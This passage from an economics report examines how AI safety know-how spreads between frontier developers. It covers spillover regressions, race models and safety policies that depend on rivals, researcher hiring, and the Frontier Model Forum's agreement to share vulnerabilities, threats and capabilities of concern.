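Bloom and colleagues applied this to just over 700 US firms, using data from the early 1980s to 2001. The two closeness measures had a correlation of 0.469, so each accounted for only about 22% of the variation in the other, and many pairs of firms were close on one measure but distant on the other. Bloom and colleagues estimated that research returned 55% to society and 21% to the firm that paid for it. The 21% includes sales taken from competitors. The 55% leaves out those sales, because one firm's gain is another's loss, and adds the value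 of what other firms learned.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the work with 1,985 firms and most of the data running to 2015. They estimated a social return of 58% and a private return of 14%. Each cell in the table gives the effect of the technical pool, then the effect of the product pool. An asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

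| Outcome | 2013 estimates | 2019 estimates | 2019, using tax changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | 0.381 / −0.083 | 0.324 / −0.086 | 0.102* / −0.085 |
| Patents | 0.417 / 0.043* | 0.284 / −0.079 | 0.269 / −0.087 |
| Productivity | 0.191 / −0.005* | 0.236 / −0.010* | 0.287 / −0.010* |
| Research spending relative to sales | 0.100* / 0.083 | 0.125 / 0.054 | 0.198 / 0.050* |

In the 2019 figures, a 10% larger technical pool goes with a firm's market value being about 3% higher, and a 10% larger product pool goes with it being about 0.8% lower. The two pools tend to grow together but affect market value in opposite directions, so leaving either out of the calculation makes the other look less important.

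The last column deals with a common cause. A new technology can raise the market value of every firm in a field and lead them all to do more research, and it will then seem that each firm benefited from the others' research. The economists therefore looked for changes in research that came from the tax system. With a research credit c and a corporate tax rate t, the tax-adjusted cost of a dollar of research is:

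ρ = (1 − c − t) / (1 − t)

If t is 30%, a new 10% credit lowers ρ from 1 to about 0.86. States changed their credits at different times, so the credit a firm could get depended on where its laboratories were. Lucking and colleagues averaged ρ for each firm over the states where its inventors lived. They then added up the other firms' costs, using the same closeness weights as before, and used the result as an instrument for each pool. The idea is that a credit in Texas makes research cheaper for firms with laboratories there, and affects a firm in Ohio only through the research that results.

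With this instrument, the estimated effect of the technical pool on market value fell by two-thirds, while the effect of rivalry hardly changed. Lucking and colleagues suggest that shocks to whole technology sectors may have inflated the original estimate. The same bias could be large in frontier AI, where investors' enthusiasm has raised many companies' valuations and research budgets together. In the decade around the dot-com boom, technology spillovers to market value were 48% larger than in the late 1980s and rivalry effects were 38% smaller, so estimates from a boom may not hold afterwards.

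The patent results changed between the two studies. Rivals' research should not affect how much a firm patents, yet in the larger sample it reduced patenting. Lucking and colleagues explain that patenting is a choice, and a firm may see less point in it when competitors are doing more research. Publishing a safety paper is also a choice. If a developer publishes less when a rival pulls ahead, a researcher who uses papers to measure knowledge will mistake the drop in papers for a loss of ability.

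### Three invented developers

The method is easiest to follow with three companies. Suppose that developers A, B and C divide their safety staff between training methods, tests and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and their sales between chat assistants, coding tools and business services:

| Developer | Safety staff shares | Product shares |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
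| B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 |
| C | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |

For A and B, the numerator of the technical formula is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36. The denominator is √0.38 × √0.36 ≈ 0.37, so their technical closeness in safety work is 0.97. Their product closeness is only 0.53. A and C have a technical closeness of 0.48 and a product closeness of 0.98.

Now suppose that B spends an extra $100 million on research and A's market value rises by $70.5 million. In another year C does the same, and A's value falls by $1 million. Let a be the change in A's value for each extra dollar in its technical pool, and b the change for each extra dollar in its product pool. In millions of dollars:

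97a + 53b = 70.5

48a + 98b = −1

The solution is a = 1 and b = −0.5. A gained $48 million by learning from C's research and lost $49 million to competition. These effects nearly cancel, so anyone who looked only at the totals would think the research hardly mattered to A.

This works because B and C differ. Suppose instead that B's closeness to A is 0.97 in safety work and 0.96 in products, and C's is 0.96 and 0.97. With the same true values of a and b, A's value would rise by $49 million after B's research and $47.5 million after C's. If the researcher overstated the first figure by $2 million, the estimate of learning (a) would double to 2.0 and that of rivalry (b) would triple to −1.5. The same error in the original example would change the estimates only to 1.03 and −0.51.

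### Why the method fails at the frontier

Real frontier developers look more like the second version. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell chat assistants, coding tools and model access, and all three have published on preference training, red teaming and interpretability. Finer categories would separate them somewhat, but a researcher would have to guess the staff numbers, because a company's patents contain little about its safety work and its papers cover only part of it.

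There are also too few frontier developers for this method. The 2019 estimates for market value used 29,688 observations, while ten developers followed for five years would supply 50. The method requires a separate baseline for each company and each year, and estimating these would use up 14 of the 50.

Even the 50 would be hard to collect. For most of their history, OpenAI and Anthropic have had no daily share price, only the valuations investors agreed to at funding rounds. Alphabet and Meta have share prices, but those depend mainly on advertising. The tax instrument would not help much either, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so a change in California's tax credit would affect both at once.

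The predicted signs may also not hold for safety research, a problem that better data would not solve. The 2013 model assumes that a competitor's research hurts other firms. But a rival that moves staff from product development to safety becomes a weaker competitor for a while, and its extra care may prevent an accident that would have damaged the whole industry. A's value could therefore rise for reasons unrelated to learning. It could also stay flat after A had learned a great deal, if customers never noticed the improvement.

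Part of the design still works, because universities and independent research groups can play the role of firm T. They know a lot about safety and take no customers from a developer. If Google DeepMind took up their methods as readily as comparable methods from Anthropic, competition would not be needed to explain the borrowing. If it favoured Anthropic's methods, rivalry would be one explanation, but Google DeepMind might instead trust results from very large models more.

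### Changes in safety effort with no learning

Competition can change how safely developers work even if none of them learns anything from another. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, show this with a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^−θ

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power used for performance and safety, A and B are constants, and s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. The exponents α and β determine how quickly performance and safety improve with extra computing power. If θ is above zero, a more capable system is harder to make safe. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and everybody loses if there is a disaster.

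If every developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, the odds of avoiding disaster fall by 16%, because the gain in performance reduces safety more than the extra safety spending raises it. With θ at 0.5, the odds rise by 19%. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when identical developers choose their spending in response to each other. Cheaper computing power makes disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if it is smaller.

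A discount on chips for one developer also affects its rivals. A modest discount can make everyone less safe by intensifying the race, while a very large one puts the favoured developer so far ahead that it has room to be careful. If two companies cut their safety work in the same year in response to chip prices, an outsider might wrongly conclude that one had copied the other.

For the same reason, the lottery for computing time suggested in the first section could show that the prize affected a rival's safeguards, but not whether the rival learned from the winner or started racing harder.

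### Does competition lower safety or raise it?

The pessimistic argument is that safety work takes time that a company in a race cannot spare. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this argument. Each team gives up some speed for safety, the fastest team wins, and the winner's level of safety determines whether disaster follows. In the model, teams can become more reckless when they know more about each other's capabilities. This finding concerns knowledge of who is ahead, not of how to make a model safe, so it does not directly count against sharing safety know-how. Jensen and colleagues cite later work by Emery-Xu and co-authors in which revealing capabilities reduces risk, except when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

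Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, make the argument without a formal model. Careful development costs money and may cause a company to fall behind its rivals. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex system is, so they will not pay the full value of extra care. Some of the harm from unsafe systems also falls on people who are not customers. A company might therefore take less care than it would like to, because it expects its rivals to take less. All three wrote as OpenAI staff, and Askell has since moved to Anthropic.

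They acknowledge that the argument depends on an advantage to being first. If that advantage is small, there is little reason to hurry, and a company that arrives later can use what the leader has already worked out. Easy learning therefore weakens the race, at least for capabilities. They also note that races without a finishing line tend to end with one company well ahead, and that a leader in that position has less reason to trade safety for speed.

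Optimists argue that companies also compete to look responsible. Askell and colleagues accept that this happens in ordinary markets, where customers avoid dangerous products and accidents damage reputations. Dario Amodei calls the AI version a "race to the top". As an example, he said in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman that Anthropic invested in interpretability before it had any commercial use, that this helped to attract researchers, and that other companies then began to do more of it. Anthropic lost some of its hiring advantage, but the field did more safety research.

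If Amodei is right about the cause, this was partly an effect of rivalry, because the other companies were competing for staff. They may also have learned the methods from Anthropic's papers or, as with sparse autoencoders, from an outside team that published at almost the same time. Companies may have taken up the work because of rivalry and learned how to do it from publications, which a study would miss if it put each case in only one category.

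The two arguments may both be right about different practices. A business customer can check whether a supplier has a published safety policy or an outside audit, and a job applicant can read its research. Neither can easily see whether the company shortened a test from six weeks to two. Competition would therefore probably spread visible practices and weaken hidden ones. Of the four grades of adoption, stated and documented adoption could rise at several companies while practice inside them got worse. Nobody outside the companies has the internal records to check this prediction.

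### A race between volunteers

Direct evidence on how people behave in such a race is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers and had them choose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development in each round. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

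The chance of a setback grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A player with a maximum of 60% who chose Unsafe half the time would face a 30% risk. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

In a further analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 people, the opponent's previous choice was the most reliable predictor of what a player did next. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. No know-how passed between the players, who had the same two buttons throughout. Even so, one player's behaviour followed the other's a round later, a pattern that researchers often interpret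 as learning when they see it in companies.

The evidence about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without them). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the coefficients add up to a slight effect in the opposite direction. Because the researchers found all these patterns after their predictions had failed, another experiment would need to confirm them.

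The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A frontier developer that cuts corners may also harm its rivals and the public, so the experiment leaves out one of the main reasons to worry about a race. Volunteers, unlike developers, don't have boards, lawyers or customers. The experiment is most useful as a warning about method, because it shows that matching behaviour can arise from competition alone.

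### How much of the speed comes from the contest?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes the harm to others. In this model, from November 2026, three developers decide how much computing power to devote to making their systems more capable. They race from a system that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all three have at stake.

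The racing developers take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, increases the time to 69 months and reduces the chance to 4.1%. These numbers are illustrative, since Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and did not estimate them from data.

Developers go faster than the common rule would allow for two reasons. They are in a contest for the prize, and each counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates for everybody (the hazard externality). Gan compares the two by asking how large a reduction in danger would persuade a developer to accept a month's delay. At racing speed, a month's delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by 0.083. A developer influenced only by impatience and the externality would accept the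 delay for any reduction above 0.0075, so the contest must be the reason developers do not slow down.

This result partly reflects how Gan set up the calculation. Gan set the strength of the contest at whatever level makes the developers race at the assumed speed, so the contest had to account for whatever the other forces did not. The contest's share also depends on the order in which the forces are removed. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but the contest's average share over both orders is 65%. That average falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

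In Gan's model, if every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. They would then slow to the pace of the common rule. A strong enough flow of knowledge would thus remove the rivalry, so researchers can't measure learning and rivalry separately and add them up. Gan notes that real publication falls well short of this, because it comes late, leaves things out and reaches foreign rivals. Publishing only safety know-how would not have the same effect, since a developer could still get ahead on capabilities.

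When one developer in the model slows down alone, its rivals slow down too, but by less. In the model they are only responding to a less intense race, though an outside observer might conclude that they had learned from the first developer's example.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. It could still reduce the danger by increasing safety work. If every developer used 25% of its computing power for safety, instead of the assumed 5%, the model's estimated risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%.

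### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies account for competition. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

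Anthropic had included a similar provision in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in October 2024. Anthropic might lower its protections if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that it would be adding little to the total risk. It said it would then also press the US government to regulate. Under its later policy, Google DeepMind compares its own risks with those that competitors already pose.

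OpenAI may have got the idea for its clause from Anthropic's text, or both companies may have worried about falling behind a less careful competitor. Either way, the clauses allow one company's safeguards to affect another's without any transfer of know-how. If one developer dropped a safeguard, another could drop its own in response. A study that treated every shared change as learning would count this as a spillover, even though both companies had become less safe.

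If OpenAI keeps its promise to acknowledge any adjustment, researchers would have a dated statement that a rival's conduct was the cause. That would be much better evidence of a rivalry effect than similar timing. The statement would still need checking, because a company that wanted to save money on safeguards could use a competitor as an excuse.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This condition depends on Anthropic's position relative to its competitors, whereas OpenAI's depends on what a rival has released. It fits the argument that a company with a comfortable lead has room to be careful. It also means that Anthropic's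 restraint could change because a competitor had trained a better model, even if nobody had learned anything new about safety. To test for that, an outsider would need to know how large Anthropic thought its lead was, including over models its rivals had not yet released.

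## Hiring as a carrier of knowledge

Frontier developers compete for researchers as well as customers, and researchers who change employers bring a lot of unpublished knowledge to the new one. The new employer benefits from that knowledge but also pays the researcher a salary. Whether the benefit counts as a knowledge spillover depends on what the salary pays for and who produced the knowledge.

### Wages as payment for knowledge

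Breschi and Lissoni (2003), in *Mobility and Social Networks*, argue that hiring may involve no spillover. If an inventor can charge a new employer the full value of their knowledge and contacts, the employer pays for everything it gains. Even if the inventor charges less, the employer has bought an input at a low price, which is a market effect.

Pakes and Nitzan (1983), in *Optimum Contracts for Research Personnel*, consider the old employer's side as well. In simplified form, their reasoning is:

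1. A company hires a scientist, and both know that the project will teach her things a rival would pay for.
2. She accepts lower pay at first, because the job raises what she can earn later.
3. Once she has the knowledge, the company offers her a bonus or a share of the profits to stay. It will pay up to L, the profit it would lose if she left.
4. A rival will pay up to G, the value of her knowledge to it. She therefore leaves only if G is greater than L.

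If all this holds, the low starting salary has already compensated the old employer. The model also suggests that safety staff should move more freely than people who know how to train more capable AI. A rival that learns a company's better test for deception will probably win few of that company's customers, so L is small and the company has little reason to outbid the rival.

Møen (2005), in *Is Mobility of Technical Personnel a Source of R&D Spillovers?*, used Norwegian data to test whether technical staff accept lower starting salaries in exchange for learning. Those in research-intensive firms earned less early in their careers and more later, which is consistent with that explanation. The pattern could also have other causes, such as companies deferring pay to discourage people from leaving.

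The argument is weaker for people who don't move for money. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety. A researcher who moves for such a reason may not ask the new employer to pay the full value of their knowledge.

### What the new employer does not pay for

However much a new employer pays a worker, the old employer, which paid for the research, gets none of it. The salary may also be less than the value the worker brings. *Is mobility of labour a channel for spillovers from multinationals* (Balsvik, 2006) studied people who left multinational companies for other Norwegian manufacturers in the 1990s. They earned just over 3% more than their new colleagues but contributed 20–25% more to productivity. Some of that gap may arise because firms that are already improving can attract such people more easily.

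In an invented case, a researcher spends three years at developer A working on a test for deception, then moves to developer B. What she learned at A is worth $6 million to B. B pays her $2 million more than it would pay an equally able researcher without that knowledge. While at A, she accepted $1 million less than she could have earned elsewhere because she expected to learn a lot.

| Who ends up with the $6 million | Calculation | Amount |
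|---|---|---|
| Developer B | $6 million − $2 million in extra pay | $4 million |
| The researcher | $2 million − the $1 million she gave up at A | $1 million |
| Developer A | What it saved on her salary | $1 million |

If the researcher counts as the producer, B received a spillover of $4 million. If A counts as the producer, its work created $6 million of value outside the company, and A received only $1 million of it and was not paid for the other $5 million. The $5 million figure matters more for deciding whether to subsidise safety research, because A decides whether the research happens. If the work would have cost A $4 million at full pay and was worth $3.5 million to A's own business, the $1 million saved on the researcher's salary turns a loss of $500,000 into a gain of $500,000.

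The spillover would be zero on both counts only if B paid her the full $6 million and she had given up $6 million at A, which few people could afford to do.

The division also depends on how quickly her colleagues learn from her. If half of the $6 million comes from methods that B's other staff pick up from her in the first year, she can afterwards threaten to take away only the other half, which weakens her bargaining position.

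### Patent citations among people who know each other

Breschi and Lissoni used the matched citation method described earlier to study 366 Italian patents applied for between 1987 and 1989, and 483 later citations to them by other Italian organisations. They then checked whether the inventors behind each pair of patents were connected.

They treated two inventors as linked if both had worked on the same patent, and built a network of these links from the patents of some 30,000 inventors. They counted two patents as connected if they shared an inventor or if a chain of links joined their inventors. Each cell below gives the share of citing patents from the same place as the cited patent, then the same share for the controls.

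| Area | All patents | Inventors not connected | Inventors connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 25.1% / 17.4% | 8.8% / 10.4% | 68.2% / 44.4% |
| Province | 38.7% / 29.8% | 22.2% / 22.4% | 82.6% / 58.6% |
| Region | 53.8% / 40.6% | 41.0% / 33.3% | 87.9% / 68.7% |

Among unconnected inventors, being in the same city or province made no difference. Being in the same region still did, which Breschi and Lissoni attribute to the concentration of Italian innovation in Lombardy. In 76 of the 483 citations, an inventor was citing their own earlier work for a different company. Breschi and Lissoni see this as a reason to doubt that citations measure spillovers, because the second company was probably paying for that person's knowledge.

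The result shows that contacts matter more than location, but it is weaker evidence about payment because the study had no data on wages. Joint patents also don't capture friendships formed at university or conferences. And if inventors come to work together because they live in the same city, then removing connected pairs removes part of the city's effect.

### A recruit's earlier inventions, before and after the move

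Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, asked whether a company makes more use of an inventor's earlier inventions after hiring that person. They took 3,976 US patents from the 1980s, each with a single inventor who later changed firms. They paired each patent with another from the same technology class and year whose inventor had stayed at the same firm. Then they counted how many times per year the hiring firm cited each patent.

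| | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 | +0.0256 |
| Control patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 | +0.0010 |

The numbers are small because each is the rate at which one firm cites one patent. Before the move, the hiring firm already cited recruits' patents nearly three times as often as the controls, so comparing the two groups only after the move would overstate the effect of hiring. Subtracting the controls' change from the recruits' gives an increase of 0.0246 citations a year. After adjusting for fixed differences between patents and for trends over time, Singh and Agrawal estimate the increase at 0.0283, or 202% of the earlier rate. The journal version of *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011) gives 219%.

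They also noticed that citations had begun to rise slightly in the two years before the move, which could mean that the firm was already turning towards the recruit's field. They therefore matched the patents again, also using earlier citations and the inventor's record, and found close matches for 2,543 of the recruits' patents. With these matches, the early rise disappeared and the estimate hardly changed, at 0.0296.

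Using this closer match, they worked out who was responsible for the additional citations:

- The recruit, in later patents of their own: 46%
- People who had previously shared a patent with the recruit: 22%
- Everyone else at the hiring firm: 32%

Nearly half of the company's apparent learning from its recruit was therefore the recruit continuing earlier work. Eight years after arriving, the recruit still accounted for more than a third of the firm's citations to the old inventions. Singh and Agrawal conclude that this dependence may let recruits claim much of the value in pay, which supports the case against a spillover. The other 54% supports the reply, because colleagues who have learned a method can keep using it if the recruit leaves.

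The recruit's true share could be smaller, because inventors may readily cite their own work, while colleagues who learned something in conversation may cite nothing.

### Moves of safety staff between developers

Safety researchers have moved both to and from Anthropic. Besides Leike and the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to focus on alignment, and left about six months later. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress, joined Anthropic in January 2026. Weeks later, Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, responsible for anticipating severe harms from its models.

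If developers resemble the firms that Singh and Agrawal studied, Anthropic may have gained only part of what Schulman knew because his stay was short. Hiring a head of preparedness could have a larger effect than hiring one more researcher, since the head can change what others do, but the two hires would count the same in a tally of moves.

The dates of a move can also help rule out hiring as the way a result spread. Neel Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's interpretability research when the company published work on sparse autoencoders in 2024, had previously worked at Anthropic. But he left before Anthropic published its 2023 paper on them, and he was already at Google DeepMind when he published a commentary on that paper. He may have brought skill in analyzing the inner workings of neural networks, but he probably learned Anthropic's results by reading them, as other outsiders did.

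The best-known figures on overall flows of staff between developers come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles. In its 2025 *State of Talent Report*, it estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost eleven to one in Anthropic's favour.

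If hiring carries safety know-how, most of it should have been going to Anthropic. But SignalFire counted engineers of all kinds, and its eight-to-one ratio doesn't show how many people moved. Even if Anthropic has a strong safety programme, its recruits may not have created it, because a company that already prioritises safety attracts people who want to work on it.

### Non-competes and trade-secret suits

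A non-compete is a contract term that stops an employee from joining a rival for a set period. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, treats nearly all such terms as void. Singh and Agrawal cite AnnaLee Saxenian's account of Silicon Valley in the 1970s, in which local electronics firms lost more than 35% of their staff each year. Most firms came to accept this turnover after early lawsuits against former employees dragged on or ended inconclusively.

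British law allows non-competes if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some UK staff to non-competes of up to a year while still paying them. During that time, a researcher's knowledge of unpublished work goes out of date, so a rival gains less from hiring them. Paying for this delay suggests that DeepMind expects to lose something when people leave. The terms do not show whether it is worried about safety know-how or only about capabilities.

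A company can also sue over trade secrets, which are valuable information that it has taken reasonable steps to keep confidential. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models after accepting a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to obtain xAI's trade secrets. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI but allowed xAI to amend its complaint. In her view, xAI had described the conduct of its former employees without alleging enough about OpenAI's own conduct.

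Like xAI, anyone trying to measure spillovers will find it easier to show that a person left with knowledge than that the new employer used it. Trade secret suits also cover only part of the knowledge that moves, since the law protects particular secrets but leaves people free to use their general skill. Kenneth Arrow observed in 1962 that legal rights are only a partial barrier, because it is so hard to define an item of information and tell it apart from similar ones.

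Neither of xAI's suits was about a safety method. A developer that sued a rival for copying a safeguard would appear to want the rival's models to be less safe, so the lack of such suits is weak evidence of how much safety know-how moves between developers.

### Comparing companies that hired an author with companies that did not

Singh and Agrawal's design can be adapted to safety practices:

1. List practices that have named authors, such as a test described in a paper.
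2. Pair each practice with every developer that did not invent it.
3. Separate the pairs in which the developer hired one of the authors from the pairs in which it did not.
4. Record whether the developer used the practice before the hire and two years afterwards. For the other pairs, use the same dates.
5. Subtract the change in the second group from the change in the first.

In an invented example, the share of pairs in which the practices are used rises from 20% to 70% where the developer hired an author, and from 10% to 30% where it did not. The estimated effect of hiring is 50 − 20 = 30 percentage points. The researcher should then check whose names appear on the later work. If most of them are recruits, they may have kept using the practice at their new employer without anyone else taking it up.

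A company may, however, hire an author because it has already decided to adopt the practice. In that case it would have adopted the practice anyway, perhaps a little later and less well. Singh and Agrawal admit that their method cannot rule this out when a firm starts using an idea at the same time as it hires the inventor for some other reason, so they write that hiring "facilitates" the use of ideas and avoid the word "causes". The problem is probably worse for safety practices, because developers often advertise for someone to build a particular kind of test.

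Job advertisements and published plans can show what a company intended before it made the offer. A non-compete also helps, because it puts a delay between the decision to hire and the recruit's arrival. If the practice appears at the new employer during that delay, the company probably didn't need the recruit for it. If it appears only after they arrive, their knowledge is a more likely cause, though the company may have been waiting for somebody to do the work.

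It would also help to look at practices the company did not hire the person for. Suppose a developer recruits an interpretability specialist who also wrote their previous company's internal procedure for reporting dangerous behaviour. If the developer adopts that procedure too, a plan made before the hire is a less likely explanation.

Singh and Agrawal suggest looking for job moves with outside causes, such as the closure of a workplace. OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team in May 2024, which gave several safety researchers a reason to leave at about the same time. Rivals did not choose the timing, but they still chose whom to hire, and the researchers chose where to go.

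Small numbers limit all of these checks. Five developers and ten practices give at most 50 pairs, and one person may have co-written several of the practices. After years of staff moving among the same few companies, it may be hard to find a developer that has never hired anyone who worked on a widely used method.

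## Agreements to share safety information

Employees who change jobs usually take knowledge with them, whether or not the old employer agrees. Rival developers also share some safety know-how on purpose. They don't pay each other for it, but each expects something in return, so the exchange falls between a knowledge spillover and a sale.

When two developers exchange safety information, it is better to record the value that flows in each direction than to subtract one from the other. Suppose developer A explains to developer B a test worth $5 million to B, and B replies with a warning, worth $3 million to A, about a security flaw. A can still use its test after explaining it, so the two companies together are $8 million better off, minus whatever each loses because its rival now has the knowledge too. Treating the warning as compensation for the test would leave a recorded spillover to B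 of only $2 million.

### How rival steel mills traded know-how

Eric von Hippel's *Cooperation between Rivals* (1987) found that engineers at competing American steel mini-mills, small plants that melt down scrap, routinely helped each other. An engineer with a problem would ask an acquaintance at another company. The acquaintance would answer if the information was not vital to his own company, and would expect a similar favour later. Some mills even trained competitors' workers for free.

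Von Hippel explained this with a simple model. Two companies each know something that the other does not. Let R be what a piece of knowledge earns a company even if its rival has it too, and ΔR the extra that it earns if the rival does not. A company's total earnings are then:

| | The rival shares | The rival does not share |
|---|---|---|
| The company shares | 2R | R |
| The company does not share | 2R + ΔR | R + ΔR |

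Both companies do better by trading than by keeping their secrets if 2R > R + ΔR, that is, if R > ΔR. In any single exchange, though, a company can earn ΔR more by taking without giving. Trading lasts because engineers deal with each other repeatedly and can stop helping anyone who doesn't return favours.

Under the model, a developer might share safety work but not capability work because exclusive use of capability work is worth more. Suppose two companies each have a different safety test, and each test is worth $4 million to any company that has it, plus $1 million to a company that has it alone. If they trade tests, they earn $8 million each, against $5 million if they don't. Now suppose they each have a method for making AI models more capable, also worth $4 million to any company that has it, but with an extra $10 million for exclusive use. Trading methods then earns each company $8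 million, against $14 million for keeping them secret.

Exclusive use probably matters more for capabilities than for safety because customers can easily compare what models can do. A developer can show that its model succeeds at a task where a rival's fails. But when a rival's model harms a customer, the developer will have trouble proving that its own is safer, since serious failures are rare, and the customer may give up on AI altogether. For know-how that prevents accidents harmful to the whole industry, ΔR could even be negative.

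Some safety work doesn't fit this argument. Customers quickly notice when a model refuses harmless requests, so a developer has a commercial reason to keep secret any method that avoids needless refusals without allowing dangerous answers.

Reciprocity can encourage research, because a company needs something to trade. But if the other companies keep sharing with a member that contributes nothing, that member has little reason to do more.

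### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that all its member companies had signed a voluntary agreement to share information. As the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains, the agreement covers three categories:

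- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, including ways around its safeguards.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share information about who may be responsible.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

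These categories cover warnings better than methods. For example, a member that found a better way to train models to be honest might not have to share it, and might not have a category to share it under.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use the information they receive only to make AI safer and more secure, for nine purposes including evaluating models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. In von Hippel's terms, this rule should lower ΔR, the extra profit a firm earns by keeping know-how to itself, because a recipient may not use the information just to make a better product. The rule would be hard to enforce because the same change can make a model both safer and a better product.

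Any developer can read a published paper, but only members receive what the Forum circulates. Economists call such information a club good, because many can use it at once but only members have access. xAI, Cohere and DeepSeek are not members. A study that counted only public documents would miss the information members share with each other, much as citation studies miss unpublished research.

If members' safeguards improved faster than those of other developers, the exchange would be only one possible explanation. The members include some of the largest companies in the industry, and they might have improved faster anyway. The Forum plans to try sharing with frontier developers that are not members. If several joined at different times, a researcher could compare how each one's safeguards changed after it joined with changes over the same period at those still waiting, although the companies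 that cared most about safety might join first.

### What the Forum has reported

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) reports that members shared information in all three categories during the agreement's first year, including security vulnerabilities, collections of "jailbreaks" (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or dangerous purposes.

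The Forum states that the information supported members' efforts to make their models safer, and in May it went further, claiming "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It has not published how many items the members shared, who received them or what changed as a result. The Forum exists partly to run this exchange, so its own favourable verdict is weak evidence. To measure the benefit, a researcher would need to know:

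- how many reports each member sent and received, by category and month
- how many of them told the recipient something new
- what the recipient changed in response, and when
- how well its safeguards worked before and after, against attacks that it had not used to design the change
- how soon it would probably have found the problem without help

In a hypothetical case, a member receives 200 reports of flaws in a year. It already knew about 120 of the flaws, and another 50 do not affect its models. It fixes the remaining 30 an average of four months sooner than it would have done alone. The exchange spares it 30 × 4 = 120 months of exposure, counting each flaw separately. If it would have fixed them only one month later on its own, the benefit falls to 30 months. The Forum could report "200 items shared" in both cases.

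Members could publish totals like these without describing the attacks, which they have good reason to keep secret. The last figure would still be a guess, but members could improve it by recording how long they take to find similar flaws that nobody reports to them.

### Sharing information about copied models

In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were also using the Forum to share information for detecting unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a rival's answers. OpenAI confirmed taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

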